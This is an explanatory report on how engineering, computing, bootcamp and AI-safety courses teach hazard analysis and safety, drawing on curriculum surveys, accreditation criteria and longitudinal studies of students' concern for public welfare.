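Departments can teach process safety in a separate course or spread it across other courses. In a 2014 survey that Harding and colleagues describe, about a third of departments had a separate course and about half spread the material across others. AIChE's education division ran a more detailed survey in 2023, which 95 institutions in the United States and Canada answered. By then, 44 per cent required a separate course and 74 per cent taught process safety throughout the curriculum, with some doing both.

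*The 2023 Timepoint in the Development of Process Safety Education* (Ford, Dahm and colleagues, 2025) compares these results with earlier surveys. The last column below converts the percentages into approximate numbers of departments.

| Year | Departments that answered | Share requiring a separate course | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 102 | 21% | 21 |
| 2012 | 106 | 27% | 29 |
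| 2014 | 81 | 37% | 30 |
| 2023 | 95 | 44% | 42 |

The percentages exaggerate the growth in required courses just after ABET introduced its clause. Between 2012 and 2014, the share of responding departments with a required course rose by ten percentage points, but the number reporting one barely changed. Fewer departments responded in 2014, and those with a course may have been more likely to do so. The evidence for growth since 2006 is stronger, because the number of departments with a required course doubled while the number responding fell slightly.

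The typical required course carries three credit hours and comes in the fourth year. Departments that spread the material across several courses most often include it in reaction engineering, process control, laboratory work and the final design project, and less often in thermodynamics or fluid flow.

Surveys of individual courses are the closest test of whether degrees teach what the Board asked for. In 2010, a quarter of departments covered reactivity hazards in their reaction engineering courses. In 2020, 68 per cent of such courses did. But 74 per cent of departments in the 2010 survey already said that they covered safety and runaway reactions, which is hard to reconcile with the Board's finding that most degrees neglected the subject, though some departments may have counted a brief mention. Coverage also did not increase in every subject. Safety was a topic in 64 per cent of courses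 on material and energy balances in 2011 and in about 48 per cent of the introductory ones in 2021, although the surveys did not ask identical questions.

Ford and colleagues also asked departments how deeply students should understand each topic, from remembering it to applying it to evaluating and creating with it. Departments expected the deepest understanding of hazard identification and process hazard analysis, and the least of codes and standards. Among the topics on managing risk, they expected the deepest understanding of protective equipment and past accidents. Departments that only spread the material across several courses expected less than those with a required course, which surprised the researchers, since both could have set the same goals. Perhaps when every instructor teaches a little safety, no one is responsible for making sure students can do a full analysis.

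SAChE's online courses are a cheap way for departments to add material. There were 36 in 2022, and 37 per cent of departments required none of them, while 34 per cent required between one and five. Ford, Aurand and colleagues, in *Analysis of the Use of SAChE Modules in Undergraduate Programs*, found that departments requiring 6 to 15 were on average about nine percentage points more likely to expect students to apply or analyse a process safety topic than departments requiring none. This may only be because departments that care about safety both require more courses and set higher goals. The researchers had gone back to their data after someone asked how courses that students take alone, online, could teach a subject that depends on discussion and open-ended problems, but data on teachers' expectations cannot answer that question.

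### Three courses at UC Davis

*Establishing Process Safety Culture in the Chemical Engineering Curriculum* (White, 2026) describes in detail how one department at the University of California, Davis, went from teaching process safety mainly in a single fourth-year design course to teaching it in three required courses.

First-year students study accidents such as the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, then write an essay on another accident, explaining which safeguards failed. In a fourth-year course, safety takes up three of 17 lectures, and groups carry out a HAZOP on one piece of equipment. In the final design project, while the design can still be changed, each team has to explain how it has made its plant inherently safer, for example by using less of a dangerous chemical. Near the end, the team does a HAZOP on a part of the plant that its instructor chooses, usually the most hazardous.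 Health, safety and risk count for a tenth of the final report's mark.

This is far more than ABET asks for. Students did worst at working out the consequences of a deviation and suggesting sensible actions. In a class of 60, only about two thirds met expectations on that part of the HAZOP assignment, while more than 93 per cent did so on each other part. The next class, of 77 students, averaged 11 out of 13 on an exam question, compared with 8.35 for the earlier class on the same question. White points out that the earlier class had spent its first year learning remotely during the pandemic, and that the later class had already answered similar questions in a midterm exam. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from practice at that kind of question.

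White's evidence shows that most of the department's students can do a HAZOP when an instructor assigns one. White also concludes that the department has made safety a core value for them, but the evidence doesn't show what they value, because they were working for marks on tasks that required them to look for hazards.

Davis also uses the accident essay as evidence for ABET's requirement on ethical responsibility. To assess this, instructors check whether students can identify the relevant parts of AIChE's code of ethics. A student could do this well without having done a HAZOP, so another university could satisfy the requirement with the essay alone.

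### Aerospace, construction and a British template

Aerospace engineers use hazard analysis heavily at work, but ABET's criteria for their degrees concentrate on modelling, simulation, testing and flight. Some universities teach system safety anyway. Pendley and Saleh (2011), in *System Safety Literacy and Multidisciplinary Engineering Education*, draw on a course that had run for several years at the Georgia Institute of Technology. They want all engineering students to learn how accidents happen in complex systems, where a technical flaw can go unnoticed for years until it combines with poor maintenance or a management decision. They leave out slips and falls, in which the person who makes the mistake is usually the one hurt.

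Pendley and Saleh favour a course that covers many industries because accidents on drilling rigs, at chemical plants and in nuclear power stations follow similar patterns. Students who study several of them should be better at imagining how a new technology could fail, and at talking to managers and operators about it. A course within one field can give students the detailed knowledge they need to find specific hazards. T2's owners would not have learned from general lessons about organisations that sodium reacts with their solvent. Pendley and Saleh say it is "fair to assume" that such teaching helps students acquire a safety culture, but they offer no measurements to support this.

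In construction, the main concern is the safety of the workers, which a building's designer can affect. For instance, a parapet high enough to serve as a guardrail protects roofers without the need for harnesses. Gambatese, Arnold and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the Symposia Series*, report on five meetings that the National Academy of Construction held between August 2022 and February 2023. People from 45 universities and 94 companies and other organisations discussed how to teach safety culture to undergraduates. Degrees in construction engineering and construction management usually include a required class on safety, while civil engineering students may have only an elective.

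Accreditors also differ in what they require students to learn about safety. The American Council for Construction Education requires every graduate to be able to create a construction project safety plan, which a teacher can assign and mark. ABET's criteria for civil engineering did not mention safety at the time of the meetings. They now do, but they only require students to explain it as one of an engineer's responsibilities.

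The meetings did lead to some new teaching. ENR, a construction industry magazine, reports that an associate professor who attended one later helped create a course at the New Jersey Institute of Technology in which students use the results of a hazard analysis to redesign a structure to be safer to build. The institute also started a minor in safety engineering. Gambatese told the magazine that similar courses exist elsewhere but are not widespread.

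British engineering institutions tried to cover every branch of engineering with one set of guidance. The Joint Institution Group on Safety Risk's *Incorporating safety, health and environmental risk issues in undergraduate engineering courses* came out in 2012 with support from the Health and Safety Executive, the national regulator of workplace safety. It offers universities 18 learning outcomes, including carrying out a risk assessment, and a list of accident reports to use as case studies. For each outcome, a university chooses one of four levels, from awareness to working without supervision.

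The group wanted every engineer to know how to identify and control hazards, and it urged the institutions to build the template into accreditation. But it accepted that awareness would be enough for many of the outcomes, and it promised universities they would not need to add modules. Those concessions make the template easier to adopt, but a department could follow it and still produce graduates who have never assessed a risk on their own.

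### Crowded timetables and reluctant teachers

The most common complaint is lack of room in the curriculum. In the 2023 AIChE survey, 24 respondents from departments without a required course said process safety was hard to fit in, and one said their department was already under pressure to cut about 15 credits. Even a separate course is hard to schedule, because students need to know some chemical engineering before they can analyse a plant, but they also need to learn about safety before they start their final design project.

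Many teachers have never worked in a plant. Survey respondents said their colleagues knew little about industrial practice and companies were reluctant to share realistic examples. White writes that he had little exposure to process safety when he began teaching in 2015, and that a training course at an oil refinery the next year shaped much of his later work. Free workshops and materials are now far more plentiful, but Daniel Crowl, who co-wrote the survey report and the field's most popular textbook, says the difficulties teachers describe in staffing a safety course have not changed since 1990.

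One respondent wrote that most students find the subject "boring" and that most teachers are not eager to take it on. People at the construction meetings also cited apathy about safety and reluctance to change the curriculum. Gambatese and colleagues attribute part of this to how universities reward staff. Promotion at research-intensive universities depends mainly on research, so a lecturer who spends a summer learning hazard analysis to teach it may gain little.

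One respondent to the AIChE survey questioned whether universities should teach process safety at all, because most of it concerns running a plant, which people can only learn in one. This is reasonable for maintenance and emergency drills but less convincing for design. Before the T2 plant made its first batch, its owners had already chosen a relief disc that opened at too high a pressure, a cooling system without a backup, and tests that stopped at 193°C.

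### Did accreditation change the teaching?

Dee and colleagues write that ABET's clause compelled departments to adjust their curricula, and Gambatese and colleagues expect any change in accreditation requirements to change degrees. Figures from chemical engineering mostly support these views. Far more reaction engineering courses cover reactivity hazards than before the clause, and twice as many departments require a safety course as in 2006.

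ABET's clause is probably not the only cause of the increase. The number of departments with a required course was already rising before the clause took effect, and SAChE had been supplying teaching materials for nearly twenty years. The explosion also gave teachers a reason to act and a memorable case to teach. Disasters can change courses without an accreditor's involvement. Pendley and Saleh note that after wind destroyed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in 1940, the effects of wind became a standard part of teaching on suspension bridges. Surveys from the same years in a branch of engineering without a similar clause would help separate ABET's influence from a general growth of interest.

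There is much less evidence on competence. Ford and colleagues cite a 2021 survey of readers of AIChE's magazine, in which 40 per cent said they had received no process safety education as undergraduates and another 37 per cent said they had received less than a semester. The results do not separate recent graduates from those who graduated decades ago, so they cannot show whether the clause helped. The 2023 survey recorded what teachers expected of students. Separate experiments have examined whether safety teaching improves students' decisions.

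Some teachers' comments in that survey suggest that students can be taught hazard analysis without becoming competent at it. One wrote that students in the department practise HAZOP but lack the experience to understand the causes and effects. Another said that students often cannot think of a single way that liquid could flow backwards through a pipe, which is one of the deviations a HAZOP team has to consider.

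## What do computing degrees and bootcamps teach about safety?

ABET requires the chemical engineering degrees it accredits to cover the hazards of the processes students learn to design, while its criteria for computing degrees have no equivalent requirement. Computing students study ethics and security but can do well in both without ever looking for ways software could accidentally injure someone. Because both subjects deal with harm, a department can easily think it has covered safety.

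### Three questions about a pill dispenser

*Computer Science Curricula 2023* (Kumar, Raj and colleagues, 2024) suggests an exercise in which students build an internet-connected pill dispenser and have to defend their choice of Wi-Fi, Ethernet or another connection. The same device is useful for telling ethics, security and safety engineering apart.

An ethics class might ask whether the dispenser should alert a patient's daughter when he skips a dose. The students would weigh his privacy against his health, and they could reasonably disagree. A security class would look for ways an intruder could read his records or change his doses.

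Safety engineering, which for software means system safety, starts with the injury. Suppose a server tells a pill dispenser to release two tablets at 8 a.m. The dispenser releases them, but the Wi-Fi drops out before its confirmation reaches the server. The server then resends the command, as if the first had been lost. The patient finds four tablets in the tray and takes them all.

Every component worked as designed apart from a brief, ordinary loss of Wi-Fi, and nobody hacked the system. An analyst using STPA would find this accident by asking when the command "release two tablets" is unsafe. One answer is "when the dispenser has already released them". At the design stage, engineers can easily prevent this by having the server give each dose its own number and the dispenser ignore any number it has already handled. Resending unanswered messages is a standard way to make software reliable,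 so a student who had learned about reliability but not about hazards might well build the dangerous version.

Security training teaches students some of what they need to know about safety. An intruder could cause the same overdose by recording the server's command and resending it, and numbering the doses helps block that too. But security and safety can also conflict. Locking the dispenser after five wrong passwords keeps out thieves, but it may also prevent a confused patient from getting his heart medicine.

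### Where ABET's computing criteria use the word "safe"

ABET's *Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs* (2025), which apply to reviews in 2026–27, require graduates to be able to recognise their professional responsibilities and make informed judgements "based on legal and ethical principles". Every accredited degree must also cover the principles and practices of security and privacy, and the effects of computing on individuals, organisations and society.

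The criteria use "safe" and "safely" only in requirements about looking after facilities and equipment and showing students how to use them. They do not mention hazard analysis or the safety of products.

The difference from engineering is clearest in ABET's design criteria. Engineering students must design solutions that meet a need "with consideration of public health, safety, and welfare", while computing students must design solutions that meet "a given set of computing requirements". If the requirements for the pill dispenser don't mention double doses, a program that releases them can still satisfy the computing criterion. The Mars Polar Lander's engineers similarly left the false touchdown signals out of the software's requirements.

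A lecturer could still teach safety under the heading of effects on individuals, for example by covering the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software faults contributed to massive overdoses in the 1980s. But a discussion of social media and elections would satisfy the same requirement.

Some computing degrees have extra criteria, as engineering degrees do.

| Degree | What the extra criteria add on harm |
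|---|---|
| Computer science | Nothing specific |
| Cybersecurity | Risk, adversarial thinking, systems thinking and eight areas of security |
| Data science | Data ethics, including fair algorithms, plus privacy and security |
| Information technology | Secure computing technologies |
| AI and machine learning (proposed in 2025) | "Ethics and responsible AI" |

Cybersecurity comes closest to safety engineering, because its students have to think about risk and how the parts of a system interact. But they learn to "maintain operations in the presence of risks and threats", and keeping a system running is not always the safe choice. For example, a dispenser that no longer has an accurate record of what it has released should probably stop and alert someone.

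ABET published new draft criteria for AI degrees for comment in October 2025. The draft requires at least 42 credit hours of AI coursework and lists ethics and responsible AI as one of seven fundamental topics. ABET's computing commission approved criteria for these degrees in July 2026, according to CSAB (2026), the lead society for computing accreditation. A final vote was due on November 6, and the criteria were to take effect in autumn 2027. A department could teach "responsible AI" through a hazard analysis of a product that relies on a model, or it could fill the topic with lectures on bias and copyright. ABET is also considering changes for all computing degrees. CSAB reports that these would make the responsible use of AI a required topic and define "professional responsibilities", with a decision due in autumn 2027.

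ABET has less influence over computing degrees than over most engineering degrees. Accreditation is voluntary, and some leading computer science departments do without it. Few software developers need a licence to practise, so they have less reason to care whether their degree is accredited.

### Eighteen hours of ethics, six of security

Departments can also follow the guidelines by Kumar and colleagues, which the professional societies ACM, IEEE Computer Society and AAAI published jointly. The guidelines are advisory and more detailed than ABET's criteria. They divide computer science into 17 areas and separate core topics for every student from topics for students who study an area in depth.

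The guidelines' *Body of Knowledge* assigns 55 of the core's 270 teaching hours to mathematics, 18 to society, ethics and the profession, 12 to AI, and 6 each to software engineering and security. The figure for security is misleadingly low, because other subjects teach material that security also needs, such as the mathematics behind encryption. With those hours included, security's total is about 28.

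The guidelines have no separate area for safety, but they include it in a unit on accountability in design, which every student is supposed to study for two hours. "Safety, security and privacy" is one item in that unit, alongside sustainability, inclusivity, the role of AI and several others. If a teacher divided the time evenly, safety would get a few minutes. The guidelines also include units on reliability, fault tolerance and software testing. These are all useful for building safe systems, but a reliable system can still be unsafe, such as a medication dispenser that consistently gives the wrong dose.

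The material on virtual reality is more specific. Students who study it learn that a headset hides the real world and makes falls more likely. One suggested task asks them to identify which technical characteristics designers should control to prevent motion sickness. This is close to hazard analysis, because students have to connect a harm to something they can change in the design. But it is outside the core, so most computer science students don't have to do it.

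Kumar wants every programmer to think about harm. In IT Brew's *Why Prof Amruth Kumar wants to make ethics unavoidable in computer science* (2024), he argues that a company is more likely to deal with ethical questions if all 200 of its programmers consider them than if a single ethics officer arrives after the fact. The guidelines therefore include ethics in most technical areas and also give it an area of its own. They take the same approach to security. SIGCSE's *The CS2023 Security Challenge* (2025), a session description from a computing education conference, says security should be "unavoidable" in a degree but warns that such changes can be easier to propose than to make.

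Chemical engineering departments that teach process safety only by spreading it across many courses have lower expectations, which suggests that this approach has a drawback. A computing department that asks every lecturer to mention safety may find that none of them sets an exercise on it.

*Navigating the Ethical and Societal Impacts of Generative AI* (2025), a review of research on computing education, describes the argument that students who learn ethics as a separate discipline may neglect it when they design AI systems. It also cites an estimate that only about 30 per cent of ethics-related subjects are compulsory. That figure depends heavily on what counts as an ethics-related subject, and it is weak evidence of how much ethics a particular student learns.

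### What ethics teachers put in their courses

In *What Do We Teach When We Teach Tech Ethics?* (2020), Casey Fiesler, Natalie Garrett and Nathan Beard analysed 115 syllabuses from university technology ethics courses. They found wide variation in both the topics and the departments that taught them. Common topics included law, privacy, philosophy and inequality.

Those topics can help students notice people a design might harm. A lecture on inequality could prompt someone to ask whether a patient with poor eyesight can read the dispenser's screen. But the student still needs a way to work through the rest of the design, including steps that don't raise an obvious moral question, such as resending a message.

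The courses in this sample may not be typical. Many of the syllabuses came from a public list to which teachers could add their own courses, and those who did may be more interested in the subject than average. A syllabus also records what a teacher planned to cover, not what students could do afterwards. Departments may teach some safety outside their technology ethics courses, in software engineering or robotics.

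### Teaching machine learning students to expect mistakes

Carnegie Mellon University has taught hazard analysis in Machine Learning in Production, a course that Christian Kästner and Eunsuk Kang developed. The course covers how to turn a model into a working product. It treats the model's mistakes as inevitable and looks at how the rest of the product should handle them.

One of its methods is fault tree analysis, which works in the opposite direction from FMEA. The analyst puts the harm at the top and works down through the events that could produce it, joining events with an "or" if any one of them would be enough and with an "and" if the harm needs all of them together.

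Imagine that the pill dispenser has a camera and a model that checks each tablet. For the patient to receive the wrong tablet, a pharmacist must load one and the model must miss it. The following figures are invented. If the pharmacist loads a wrong tablet once in 1,000 times and the model misses 5 per cent of wrong tablets in testing, the chance of harm seems to be

0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000.

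This calculation assumes that the model is no worse at catching the pharmacist's mistakes than the wrong tablets in its test. But pharmacists are most likely to confuse tablets that look alike, and so is the model. Suppose that 80 per cent of the pharmacist's errors involve lookalikes, and that the model misses 60 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the others. It would then miss 49 per cent of the errors that actually occur:

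0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.49.

The chance of harm becomes about 1 in 2,000, ten times the first estimate, although the model and its test score are the same. A student who had learned only to improve accuracy might collect more photographs of tablets. With the fault tree, the student can see other options, such as reading the barcode on the packet, which doesn't depend on what a tablet looks like.

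In the Carnegie Mellon course, students have had to apply fault tree analysis to a product that relies on machine learning and propose ways to reduce the risks they find. This is much closer to the HAZOP that chemical engineering students do than to an ethics essay. *Teaching Software Engineering for AI-Enabled Systems* (Kästner and Kang, 2020) describes the teachers' experience of the course and is useful to anyone who wants to run a similar one. The paper doesn't compare their students with others, so it can't establish whether the students became better at finding hazards in products that nobody had asked them to analyse.

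### What twenty Edinburgh students left out

A security study at the University of Edinburgh came closer to that kind of test. In *I Don't Know Too Much About It*, Tahaei, Jenkins and colleagues (2021) interviewed 20 computer science students in July 2018: six undergraduates, 11 master's students and three doctoral students. The recruitment advertisements didn't mention security or privacy, so they were less likely to attract students with a special interest in either.

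Each student began the main part of the interview by planning an app for class discussions and listing its features. The interviewer waited until the list was finished to ask which features had to do with security or privacy, so nothing had prompted the students to include either.

Most of the students listed things such as calendars, recordings and ways to manage assignments. Four of the 20 brought up security or privacy, even though ten had taken a security course. Those four included three of the ten students who had taken a course and one of the ten who hadn't. In a group this small, a gap at least that big would turn up by chance more than half the time if the courses had no effect. The interviewers also didn't ask what the courses had covered.

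The students disagreed about who was responsible for security. One doctoral student, who had taken a security course, said that a software engineer with a list of requirements should not care about anything outside it: "You are given a list, you just have to code it." Another thought that security was part of every requirement, written down or not. Others left security to the operating system, a separate security team, the company or the law.

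The first student's view closely matches ABET's phrase about "a given set of computing requirements", though the phrase probably didn't shape it, since the student was in Britain and may never have heard of ABET. In student projects, a lecturer often hands out a specification and gives full marks for meeting it. Tahaei and colleagues suggest that this may be why security was not an early priority for some of the students.

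Many of them also relied on code that strangers had posted online. One said he assumed that if a few thousand people liked a project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, someone would have reported any problem, though he added that this was perhaps foolish. Copying code is normal in software, and a well-maintained library is usually safer than a beginner's own attempt at encryption. The danger is that everyone who uses the code may assume someone else has checked it.

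Tahaei and colleagues found that these attitudes matched many that earlier studies had reported among professional developers. Professionals also pass responsibility for security from one team to another and copy examples from the internet. The researchers conclude that such habits may form early, which would be a good reason to teach security before students start work.

Several of the students had already worked in industry, so they could have picked up their attitudes there instead. The researchers also noticed that the students' ideas about hackers resembled those of ordinary home users, so perhaps people keep the attitudes they had before they learned to program. The researchers can't distinguish between these explanations, because they did not interview professionals or follow the students into work. The study also took place at one university in the summer, when most undergraduates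 were away.

Students regularly see news reports about stolen data, yet 16 of the 20 planned an app without mentioning security or privacy. This is worrying for safety because accidents without an attacker get less attention in computing courses, so students might think of them even less often. However, nobody asked the Edinburgh students about such accidents, and an app for class discussions is unlikely to injure anyone. Asking students to plan the pill dispenser would be a better test.

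Even someone who remembers to check can check the wrong thing. Tahaei and colleagues recount an earlier case in which a developer checked whether an app's connection was secure by looking at the data passing through it, saw that the data was scrambled, and concluded that the connection was secure. But the app wasn't verifying who was at the other end, so it could have been sending the scrambled data straight to an attacker.

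### Three or four months to a software job

Many developers never take a computing degree. In a 2019 survey by the programming site Stack Overflow, which Tahaei and colleagues cite, about 62 per cent had a degree in computer science, computer engineering or software engineering. Some of the others learn to program at a bootcamp.

Bootcamps usually last three or four months, according to *Who's coding?* (Miltner, Kadar-Satat and colleagues, 2026), a study of bootcamps in the United Kingdom. They promise to turn adults with little or no experience into software developers or data scientists. In February 2024, the British government announced a total of £550 million for "skills bootcamps" in computing and data.

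The researchers surveyed 193 people who had attended a British bootcamp. About 71 per cent already had a degree, and half had some earlier experience of the subject. Thirty-five per cent had mainly studied software engineering, another 35 per cent web development and 25 per cent data science. So for many people a bootcamp is a second or third stage of education. Someone trained as a chemical engineer could arrive knowing how to do a HAZOP and have classmates who have never heard of one.

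Bootcamps teach largely through practical work, including group projects and briefs from clients. They also spend time on job applications and interviews. A client's brief could be a good way to teach students about hazards, since the client has real users. It could also strengthen the habit of building whatever the client requests.

Eighty-five per cent of participants thought the course was worth the time, and 68 per cent would do it again. These ratings measure whether people felt they got what they came for, which was usually a better or more secure job, so they don't show whether the course covered safety. Only 10 per cent had enrolled mainly for reasons unrelated to work, such as wanting to make a difference in the world.

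Miltner and colleagues recruited respondents through bootcamps, social media and personal contacts because no list of all British participants exists. People with strong feelings about their course may have been more likely to answer. The survey closed in August 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and programming has changed a great deal since. Students can now get a working program from an AI model in minutes, so knowing what to ask about the program is a larger part of the job.

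In *Leveraging Learning Collectives* (2023), Ece Kaynak studied how bootcamps turn newcomers into developers. Her 17 months of fieldwork in the San Francisco Bay Area included 80 interviews and eight months observing two bootcamps. She found little teaching by experts. Students learned from each other through pair programming and group projects. Recent graduates stayed on as instructors, assistants and mentors, although most were only a few months ahead. The bootcamps also encouraged students to teach themselves by drawing on the knowledge of other programmers.

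This worked well enough for students to become employable developers and start to see themselves as developers. It also gave them practice at asking for help, which beginners in any technical job need. But it has an obvious weakness for safety. People in other occupations learn a good deal from colleagues who remember what went wrong last time. A recent graduate can explain why a program won't run but has probably never dealt with a product that hurt somebody. Asking other programmers online may not fill that gap, since popular answers can contain insecure code, as Tahaei and colleagues point out.

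Working in pairs might help with this, because while one person types, the other has time to wonder what happens if the Wi-Fi drops out. Whether students raise such questions would depend on what the bootcamp rewards. Kaynak studied how people enter an occupation, and Miltner and colleagues studied who benefits from bootcamps. Neither set out to measure what students learned about safety, so we can't tell from their findings whether bootcamp graduates are better or worse at safety than people with computing degrees.

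A short course can include safety. A 14-week bootcamp has about 70 working days, and working through the dispenser's commands with STPA's four questions would take an afternoon. Finding an instructor who knows the method is harder, and chemical engineering departments have struggled with this for decades.

### Short courses in AI safety

Other bootcamps are for people who are already worried about AI. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, has run several-week courses in London where participants write code to train models, examine their inner workings and test them for dangerous behaviour. ML4Good has held residential camps of about ten days that combine programming with talks and discussions about risk. BlueDot Impact has taught mainly online, in small groups that read about a topic and then discuss it with a facilitator.

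Unlike a coding bootcamp, these courses make harm their main subject, especially severe risks from advanced AI. Students in Carnegie Mellon's course start with a particular product and look for ways it could hurt its users, while those at ARENA are more likely to study the model itself, for example by designing a test of whether it deceives people. The two approaches overlap when a researcher has to explain how a behaviour in a test could lead to harm outside it, as a hazard analysis would require. But a person could become very good at examining models without learning to ask what happens when a hospital connects one to a pill dispenser.

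When admitting students, a typical coding bootcamp looks for motivation and has few formal requirements. ARENA chooses from a pool of applicants and has tested their programming, because its material is hard to follow without that skill. People who apply to courses like ARENA have usually decided beforehand that AI risk matters, so a final survey showing that they are concerned about it reveals little about the teaching.

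Selective admissions can make career outcomes misleading too, though these are a more tempting measure because organisers want their graduates to work on AI safety. Suppose a course admits 40 of 400 applicants, and a year later 20 of the 40 have jobs in AI safety. The organisers could truthfully report that half their graduates entered the field. But they had picked the most skilled and committed applicants, and perhaps 16 of the 20 would have found such jobs anyway, in which case the course made a difference to four people.

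Comparing graduates with all rejected applicants would still overstate the course's effect. If 36 of the 360 rejected applicants found similar jobs, their rate would be 10 per cent against the graduates' 50 per cent. The course would appear to have raised the chance of getting such a job by 40 percentage points, when in this example it raised it by 10, from 40 to 50 per cent. Follow-up surveys can distort the result further, because graduates with a job in the field have more reason to stay in touch with the organisers than those who went back to their old work.

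A lottery would give a fairer answer. The organisers could first set aside the applicants they are certain to accept or reject, then draw names from the rest and follow both the winners and the losers. Researchers would need nearly 400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 40 to 50 per cent. A residential course with 30 places would have to run at least 13 times to fill one group, but an online course with hundreds of places could fill it in one run.

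## Do students care more or less about public safety by graduation?

Researchers can test whether students' attitudes change during a degree by asking the same people the same questions at the start and again near the end. The best-known study to do this found that engineering students became less concerned about public welfare. A later study at other universities found almost no change. Neither tested whether students could find a hazard, and few of the questions mentioned safety.

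### Four beliefs

The sociologist Erin Cech, in *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014), followed 326 engineering students at four US colleges. Just over half attended MIT. The rest attended the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Smith (a women's college) or Olin (which teaches only engineering). Cech surveyed them in their first year and again in their third or fourth. Her third survey, 18 months after graduation, covered only those who took engineering jobs.

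For three of the beliefs Cech tracked, students rated how much a successful career depends on professional and ethical responsibilities, on understanding the consequences of technology, and on understanding how people use machines. The fourth, which she calls social consciousness, is the average of how important students personally consider improving society, being active in the community, promoting racial understanding and helping people in need.

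All four beliefs declined, and they had not recovered among graduates in engineering jobs. In a 2014 interview in the professional society NSPE's magazine, *Does Engineering School Lower Student Concern for Public Welfare?*, Cech said she had thought the beliefs might stay the same and was surprised by how much they fell.

*Trained to Disengage?* (Cech, 2010), an earlier analysis, gives the size of each change for 245 students who entered the same colleges in 2003 and stayed in engineering. The students rated the career beliefs from 1 to 5.

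| Belief | First year | Third or fourth year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional and ethical responsibilities | 4.31 | 4.19 | −0.12 |
| Understanding the consequences of technology | 4.39 | 3.94 | −0.45 |
| Understanding how people use machines | 4.28 | 3.55 | −0.73 |
| Social consciousness | 2.90 | 2.72 | −0.18 |

The drop of 0.73 is the most worrying for system safety, because a designer who isn't interested in how people use machines is unlikely to foresee a student reaching into a robot that someone else is about to enable. Still, the average third-year rated understanding how people use machines above the midpoint of the scale. Ratings for professional and ethical responsibilities, the wording closest to an engineer's formal duty to the public, hardly changed.

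### How much did the programmes matter?

Cech also asked students how important ethical and social issues, the policy implications of engineering, and a broad education were to their programmes. On average, students rated these close to "somewhat important", and mathematics and science close to "very important". She then tested whether students who saw less emphasis on ethics and society in their first year lost more concern later.

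The emphasis students saw on ethical and social issues was linked to how their beliefs changed, but only weakly. Emphasis, gender and college together explained about 4 per cent of the variation in how much students' career beliefs changed, and about 6 per cent for social consciousness. Cech nevertheless describes the link as causal. The same analysis showed no link between emphasis and the largest fall, which was in how much students valued understanding how people use machines. In Cech's 2014 study, however, students who had seen more emphasis rated this understanding higher in the later survey.

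The measure of emphasis also has a weakness, because it relies on students' own impressions. A student who cares about ethics may remember a lecture on it that a classmate has forgotten. She would then report both more emphasis and more concern than the classmate, even though they took the same course.

Comparing colleges partly avoids this problem. Olin and Smith had new programmes that explicitly tried to stress ethics. In the 2014 study, Smith students rated professional and ethical responsibilities about half a point higher than MIT students did, but there were no other clear differences in beliefs among the four colleges. *Culture of disengagement in engineering education*, a summary of the study from the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, notes that stronger emphasis at some colleges did not readily lead to stronger commitment. That is discouraging for anyone hoping to fix the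 problem with a new curriculum, although the study included only about 50 students each from Olin and Smith.

### Keeping technical work apart from politics

Cech blames a "culture of disengagement" that rests on three beliefs. One is depoliticisation, the belief that engineers can and should keep technical work separate from politics and culture. A homework problem might give the weight on a shelf bracket and ask how thick the bracket must be, without mentioning who will sit under the shelf. Students who solve hundreds of such problems learn to see facts about the people affected as outside engineering, even if none of their teachers is hostile to public welfare.

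Another belief, which Cech calls technical-social dualism, is that technical and social skills are separate and that the technical ones are more valuable. An engineer who holds it might improve a pill dispenser's motor but leave it to someone else to watch a patient struggle with the screen.

The remaining belief is meritocratic ideology, which holds that talented, hard-working people succeed and that those who fail have themselves to blame. In the NSPE interview, Cech argues that this belief makes public welfare seem like an illegitimate topic, since engineers have little reason to address poverty if it is the fault of the poor.

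She also gives an example of the problems disengagement can cause. A computer science graduate student told her about software his lab was designing to help autistic children recognise emotions in faces. Several high-school students on a tour couldn't get it to work, and one of them said, correctly, that it didn't work on black people. Everyone in the lab was white, and nobody had thought to try it on anyone else. The lab would have found this technical fault by asking who would use the software, which sounds like a social question.

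The explanation is plausible, but Cech's surveys don't test it, because she didn't ask students whether they held any of the three beliefs. A researcher could test it by asking students about these beliefs, starting in first year, and checking whether those who adopt them during the degree are the ones who lose concern.

### Other reasons for the decline

Cech followed only engineering students, so students of history or biology may have changed just as much. UMBC, a university in Maryland, quotes her acknowledging that young adults may simply grow more cynical, but adding that an engineering degree that fails to counteract this is also a problem. That is a fair but separate criticism of the universities, because if students in every field grow more cynical, engineering courses are not the cause.

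First-years may also rate every factor in a successful career as very important because they know little about working life, then become more selective after a summer job. A researcher could test this by checking whether ratings of other factors, such as pay or technical skill, also fell. The 2010 paper does not report those ratings.

The students were also unusual. Their family income averaged about $99,000, well above the national average at the time, and most attended highly selective colleges. Cech told the magazine that a study of this size "can't be the final word".

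### Four other universities, twelve years later

In *Measures of Ethics and Social Responsibility Among Undergraduate Engineering Students* (2024), Howland, Jesiek and colleagues surveyed 757 first-years at Arizona State, Brigham Young, Colorado School of Mines and Purdue in autumn 2015. They repeated the survey in 2017 and early 2019. To check Cech's result, they built a social consciousness scale from four questions very similar to hers.

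| Study | Students | First year | Fourth year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cech, 2014 | 326 | 2.94 | 2.74 |
| Howland and colleagues, 2024 | 278 | 2.97 | 2.95 |

Concern among Cech's students fell modestly, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely people in a group differ. If you picked a first-year and a fourth-year at random, the fourth-year would show less concern about 57 per cent of the time. In the later study, students' concern barely changed. A rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that chance alone would produce a gap this large between the two studies about one time in 50, so differences in the students, the period or the questions probably affected the results.

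The difference in period may well explain why the results differ. In Cech's 2010 analysis, the importance students gave to promoting racial understanding fell by 0.39 points, more than any other part of social consciousness, while the importance of improving society fell by only 0.08. Among the later students, promoting racial understanding became more important. Howland and colleagues point out that their surveys spanned the 2016 presidential election and intense national debate about race, so the scores may reflect the news as much as anything that happens in an engineering school. The answer choices also differed, ranging from "very unimportant" to "very important" for Cech's students and from "not important" to "essential" for the later students.

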